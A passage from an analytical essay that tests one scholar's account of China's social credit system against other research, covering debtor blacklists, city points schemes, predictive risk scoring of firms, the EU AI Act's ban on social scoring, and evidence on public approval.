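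Yu's claim that scoring is not unique to China is better supported. In her Digital Asia Hub interview, she cited research that places social credit within a global trend of governments adopting data techniques that banks and insurers already use. Loubere and Brehm give examples from business. Affirm, a lender in San Francisco, has experimented since 2013 with using social media data to assess car buyers, and the Hong Kong company Lenddo told a borrower's Facebook friends when the borrower missed payments. Months before it ran headlines about digital dictatorship, The Economist praised lenders in developing countries for using psychometrics and personal digital data.

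The comparison is embarrassing for the newspaper, but it doesn't refute the data state argument. Cheung and Chen themselves discuss the dangers of datafication in the West. A defender can also answer that a private lender may refuse someone a loan but can't order airlines and government departments to turn him away too. Loubere and Brehm, who, like Yu, dislike treating China as exotic, find the global trend "rather more worrisome" because it is global.

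Yu's remaining objection is that extensive surveillance "does not equal total control". She and Creemers note that many technologies do not work as intended and that automation has not reached local and grassroots offices. They are right, and the point helps correct headlines about digital totalitarianism, but a system can do great harm without controlling everything. Their chapter describes the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the policing database best known from Xinjiang, which combines automatically collected data with information that local staff enter by hand. Surveillance can put people in camps even when it is clumsy and labour-intensive. Yu and Creemers acknowledge the danger when, drawing on research about the "dataist state", they describe a power that is "omnipresent in the social body yet lacks public accountability".

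### The European ban on social scoring

The portrayal has also influenced how Europeans discuss regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, Cerrina Feroni writes as vice-president of Italy's data protection authority and treats China as the prime example of social scoring. *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025) contrasts the European Union's ban on social scoring with China's 2024–2025 plan to develop social credit further.

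The ban is part of the EU's AI Act and has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, when the resulting score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. The European Commission's 2021 draft applied only to public authorities and referred to scoring people's "trustworthiness", the term at the centre of China's policy. The final law drops that word and also covers private companies.

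The Act's definition is a useful test of China's system, even though the Act doesn't govern what Chinese authorities do at home. Much of the system would fall outside that definition. The blacklists mainly target companies, which the ban isn't designed to protect. Judges decide whom to put on the debtor list, and volunteers did the scoring in the local points schemes, so neither looks much like an AI system that produces a social score. Yet the debtor list has the kind of consequence the Act is meant to prevent, as when a school turns away a child because of a parent's unpaid debt.

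Sesame Credit comes closer to the definition because software calculated its scores, though it is debatable whether missing out on a perk counts as "unfavourable treatment". A system like the one Lin fears, which predicted behaviour and then worsened someone's access to healthcare, would fit the ban much better. But the ban would not stop a European court from keeping a list of debtors by hand and barring them from trains. Opponents would have to challenge that under other laws, such as those protecting fundamental rights.

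## What other scholars' findings say about her view

Yu adopted the view that China has no single, algorithm-driven social credit system later than her future co-editor, Creemers, who set it out in May 2018, more than a year before her own essay described algorithmic scoring. In *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, Creemers (2018) described an "ecosystem of initiatives" run by ministries, local governments and companies. He wrote that the blacklists involved no scoring, because a person is either on a list or off it. The only automated function he could document was a central system that flagged people for closer scrutiny if they appeared three or more times on agencies' lists of misconduct too minor for a blacklist.

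Later researchers have mostly confirmed this picture. Yu's agreement with it therefore tells us little about the more specific parts of her account.

### One system, and how automated?

In his 2019 essay *Untrustworthy*, Jeremy Daum divides social credit into three "discrete pillars": financial credit reporting, blacklists with joint punishment for lawbreakers, and moral education. A fraud conviction would matter to all three, but they have different goals, methods and even terminology. Daum's scheme works better than Yu's later split between *zhengxin* and *xinyong* because it puts the blacklists in their own category.

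The points schemes are more numerous and more varied than Yu's later work suggests. Chen and Grossklags reviewed policy documents, websites and apps between February and May 2024 for *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*. They found 56 schemes that score individuals, mostly in the richer east. Cities run 55 of them, and Hainan province runs the other. In Changde, people gain 20 points for a charitable donation and lose 30 for breaking a public smoking ban. Hangzhou has a big data laboratory to refine its score and keeps the formula secret. Hohhot had no clear scoring method.

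The variety of the schemes supports Yu, but their number is harder to reconcile with her 2025 statement with Creemers that attempts to embed social credit in everyday life "failed". Hangzhou's scheme alone had over five million registered users. Registering for an app isn't the same as caring about a score, though, and public documents can't show how many of the 56 schemes anyone uses. The Wire China (2023) quotes Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics at the Free University of Berlin, who thinks that scoring individual citizens is "almost impossible" even for China's capable local governments. Both findings could be right if the surviving schemes are more like a shop's loyalty card than a register of all residents. Chen and Grossklags call participation compulsory, but they seem to infer this from the schemes' target group, adults who live and work in the city. Rongcheng's rules and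 research by MERICS suggest that participation isn't compulsory.

The central government also scores cities, which suggests a tighter central design than the "loose" one Yu describes. A centre attached to the NDRC scores every city out of 100 and ranks them monthly. Of those points, 28 are for the collection, accuracy and security of credit data, and 53 are for how the city applies social credit, mostly to companies. The scheme gives no separate weight to personal scores, and a city can lose many points for using credit measures too broadly. Chen and Grossklags found little evidence of what happens to a city with a low score, though they think it could affect officials' careers.

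Local officials still have choices within this framework. Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hobbling Big Brother*, found that officials pursue the easier and less risky goals and deal with businesses before the public. But fragmentation may not always protect residents. In 2022 ten cities agreed to work towards recognising one another's personal scores, and Chen and Grossklags point out that such agreements could extend control over individuals nationwide without a single system. Fan Liang, lead author of the paper that called social credit a "state surveillance infrastructure", agrees that most foreign discussion has distorted the system, but he considers the local versions "already a tool for social control", which is close to Yu's own description.

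The evidence on automation is more specific than Yu's broad use of the word. Yu and Creemers cite Ulrik Roehl's scale, which runs from no automation, through software that gathers data or suggests a decision, to software that decides by itself. The courts' debtor list belongs at both ends of that scale, because a judge decides to list someone and a booking system then refuses the ticket without any further human decision. Zuo (2024), in *Automated law enforcement*, found that the list works largely without machine learning or heavy statistics. MERICS notes that elsewhere in the system, "digitalisation" can mean uploading a spreadsheet.

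Regulators have begun to use prediction in supervising companies, so Creemers's 2018 finding that social credit involved no probabilistic assessment is out of date for companies. According to The China Story, regulators are building an index that estimates how likely a firm is to break the law and how much harm that would do. A medicine factory therefore counts as a greater risk than a classical music company. The result determines how many random inspections a firm gets, and some pilot programs have treated a young legal representative as a warning sign. Chen and Grossklags report that a model in Zhejiang has classed 186,000 firms as high risk, 238,000 as medium and 2.23 million as low, and that officials have used it in 220,787 inspections.

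Yu mainly adds an interest in culture and in how people live with the system. Knight's doctoral thesis at Leiden, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), has since given the cultural argument better historical support. Knight traces social credit to a "moral crisis" that Chinese officials and scholars perceived in the 1990s and 2000s. In 2008, contaminated infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital, and thousands of badly built schoolhouses collapsed in an earthquake. Knight argues that the Communist Party instinctively looked for a technological fix.

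This fits the "pan-moralism" that Yu sees in Chinese governance. Knight also gives more practical causes for what officials called a moral problem, including weak contract enforcement, long supply chains and a legal system that had not caught up with private business.

In a China Quarterly review quoted on the publisher's page, Marianne von Blomberg writes that Yu and Creemers's 2025 book "succeeds in its stated aim" of treating China as more than a contrast to the West. This doesn't settle much about Yu's view, because publishers select favorable quotes and this one concerns the book's approach rather than its claims about social credit.

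### How hard it bites

In 2023 Yu put more weight on incentives than on punishment, and she was right about the points schemes. They mostly advertise rewards, such as cheaper parking, library loans without a deposit and hospital treatment before payment. Chen and Grossklags found that they often mention no penalty for a low score. Jeremy Daum observes that a drunk driver has more to fear from the criminal sentence than from the lost points.

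Some of the points systems that matter most to individuals may not be part of social credit. Yu and Creemers write that cities such as Shenzhen use points tied to household registration to attract skilled migrants and to allocate rights and public goods, and their book includes a chapter by Anne-Christine Trémon on Shenzhen's systems. A migrant family with too few points in Shenzhen could lose far more than a Rongcheng resident who quarrels with neighbours.

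Yu's emphasis on incentives doesn't fit the blacklists, which are meant to punish. Creemers noted in 2018 that the penalties are disproportionate by design, because they are added to the ordinary punishment for the offence.

Haemin Jee, who wrote the 2025 book's chapter on social credit as a "law-enforcing tool", has the broadest evidence on whom the lists affect. Jee's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Credit for compliance* (2022), starts from the problem that authoritarian governments want people to obey the law, but courts strong enough to make them obey might also constrain the government. Jee argues that China responded by adding a new layer of institutions that collects information about offenders and imposes extra penalties, without strengthening the courts.

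Jee's data from local blacklists confirm that firms are the main targets, for offences such as tax evasion, pollution and breaches of labour law. Jee also used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups change over the same period, and found that cities with social credit pilots enforced laws better than similar cities without them but had no more political oversight. The design accounts for fixed differences between the groups, such as wealth, but is less able to rule out that the pilot cities were already improving faster. This is a concern because cities join the model-city programme voluntarily, as Chen and Grossklags note, and those that volunteer may already be keen on enforcement.

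Jee's findings support Yu and Creemers when they call social credit a compliance tool, though not one mostly limited to finance.

Zuo, a legal scholar at the University of Essex, interviewed 15 people in Shanghai in April 2021, and their accounts show how a listing works in practice. They included government officials, court administrators and employees of state-owned companies. All of them worked on the official side, and Zuo found them through personal and professional contacts. Zuo did not record most of the interviews but took close notes. The interviews are good evidence of how officials use the lists, but not of how the lists affect debtors.

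They described courts with far more unpaid judgments than judges to enforce them. An overworked judge can list a debtor on preliminary evidence, usually under a vague heading for "other situations", and then wait for assets to turn up. A supervising official complained that judges "just throw" cases onto the list, and warned that it must not become an excuse for "lazy government". (The top court's 2024 instruction to spare debtors who can't pay may have made judges more careful since.)

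After the listing, the railways and airlines apply the ban under agreements they made with the top court in 2014 and 2015. Zuo asks what would happen to a single mother on the list who needed to fly across the country to see her child in hospital. She could not appeal at the airport and would have to ask the judge who listed her to correct the decision. The judge would have 15 days to answer. If the judge refused, she would have ten days to apply to a higher court, which would have another 15 days to answer, and enforcement would continue in the meantime.

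Local judges can't make exceptions for individual debtors. Two court administrators told Zuo that the Supreme People's Court controls the restrictions from Beijing. They said they had wanted local judges to manage the details but found this "infeasible". They thought the rigidity could be self-defeating, since a company that suddenly can't do business won't be able to repay its debts. Some courts in Hangzhou had begun vouching for debtors to let them keep trading.

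This is a serious exception to Yu's picture of flexible practices that vary from place to place. In her story of the Beijing gate, residents could bargain because the compound's manager could switch off the cameras. A Shanghai judge had no comparable way to suspend the ticket ban. Yu is right that much of social credit is low-tech and decentralised. The debtor list is also low-tech, but it is centralised, which leaves less room for negotiation.

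The supervising official also feared that the lists would stop working if more than 3 per cent of the population were under sanctions, because people would get used to it and lose their fear. The debtor list was well below that level in June 2022, with 7,503,034 names, or about 0.5 per cent of the population (Zuo's figure of 0.05 per cent is a slip). However, other blacklists add to the total, and some provinces use the debtor list heavily. Zhejiang's courts listed the equivalent of 1.2 per cent of the province's population between 2013 and 2021.

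### What public approval shows

Yu's 2019 claim that most urban Chinese support social credit agrees with other research. The ethnographer Xinyuan Wang spent 16 months in Shanghai in 2018 and 2019, where she talked to about 500 people and spent at least 15 hours with around a third of them. In *Hundreds of Chinese citizens told me what they thought* (2019), she reports that most seemed to welcome the system. The subject came up in ordinary conversation, so her questions are unlikely to have steered their answers.

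They mainly talked about fraud. One man didn't want his mother to use a smartphone because of online scammers, and a woman looking for a nanny had hidden cameras in her home. People hoped blacklists would stop offenders from setting up a new business in the next province. Many also believed that the West had solved the problem long ago. They told an apocryphal story about a Chinese graduate abroad who couldn't find a job because her credit record showed she had once dodged train fares. Foreign newspapers were condemning an imaginary Chinese system at the time, and some people in Shanghai had a similarly mistaken view of the West.

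It is hard to know what these people were approving of. According to Wang's own article, Chinese citizens will get a score based on their deeds once the system is complete, which didn't happen. Few people knew about the points schemes that did exist, as Jeremy Daum also noted that year. Approval of a plan to catch swindlers is weak evidence that people would also approve of banning a bankrupt shopkeeper from travelling.

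In *Media framing and public support for China's social credit system*, Xu, Krueger and colleagues (2025) used an experiment with 1,600 people in China to test whether opinions of the system change when people hear more about it. They varied whether participants saw a Western or a Chinese framing of the system, and whether participants were told that it monitored financial or social behaviour. Support was lower with the Western framing only among participants told that the system monitored social behaviour. The framing made no difference among those told that it monitored financial behaviour.

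The result fits Yu's distinction between *zhengxin* and *xinyong*, and her report that popular discontent helped end the everyday schemes. It fits less well with her complaint that the dystopian reading "denies the narratives" of Chinese people, because some of them apparently find that reading persuasive when they hear it, at least as a description of social monitoring.

People in China hear the government's version much more often. In *Protecting society from itself*, Steinhardt and Göbel (2026) hand-coded a sample of more than 1,500 from almost 72,500 posts about social credit written on the social media platform Weibo between 2014 and 2021. The dominant argument was that society had lost its norms and needed surveillance to restore them. State-affiliated accounts often attached this argument to a recent case of dishonest or uncivil behaviour, and private accounts repeated it to some extent.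 Posts that framed the problem in terms of fraud and punishment got more engagement.

Wang's informants talked in much the same way, so state framing probably explains part of their support, but it can't explain all of it. Parents didn't need a state-run Weibo account to learn that infant formula had killed babies, and a government message will persuade more people if it builds on real experience.

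Fear may also explain the lack of criticism. Steinhardt and Göbel found little criticism about privacy or control, and systematic deletion didn't explain this, although some critical posts seem to have disappeared once they attracted attention. Their method can't count the posts that people decided not to write. Fear is a less likely explanation in Shanghai, where Wang knew many of the people well and found them willing to talk politics in private.

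The approval also seems shallow. Jee surveyed residents subject to social credit and found that it did not make them feel more watched or think the state was stronger, more competent or more legitimate. Yu's use of Foucault implies that the system is a way of shaping how citizens see themselves and their government. If so, it had done little to change how these residents saw their government.

Surveys also include few of the people with the most reason to object. At the 2022 rate, a representative sample of 1,600 adults would include only about ten people on the debtor list. Even if all ten hated the system, they would change the overall result by less than one percentage point.
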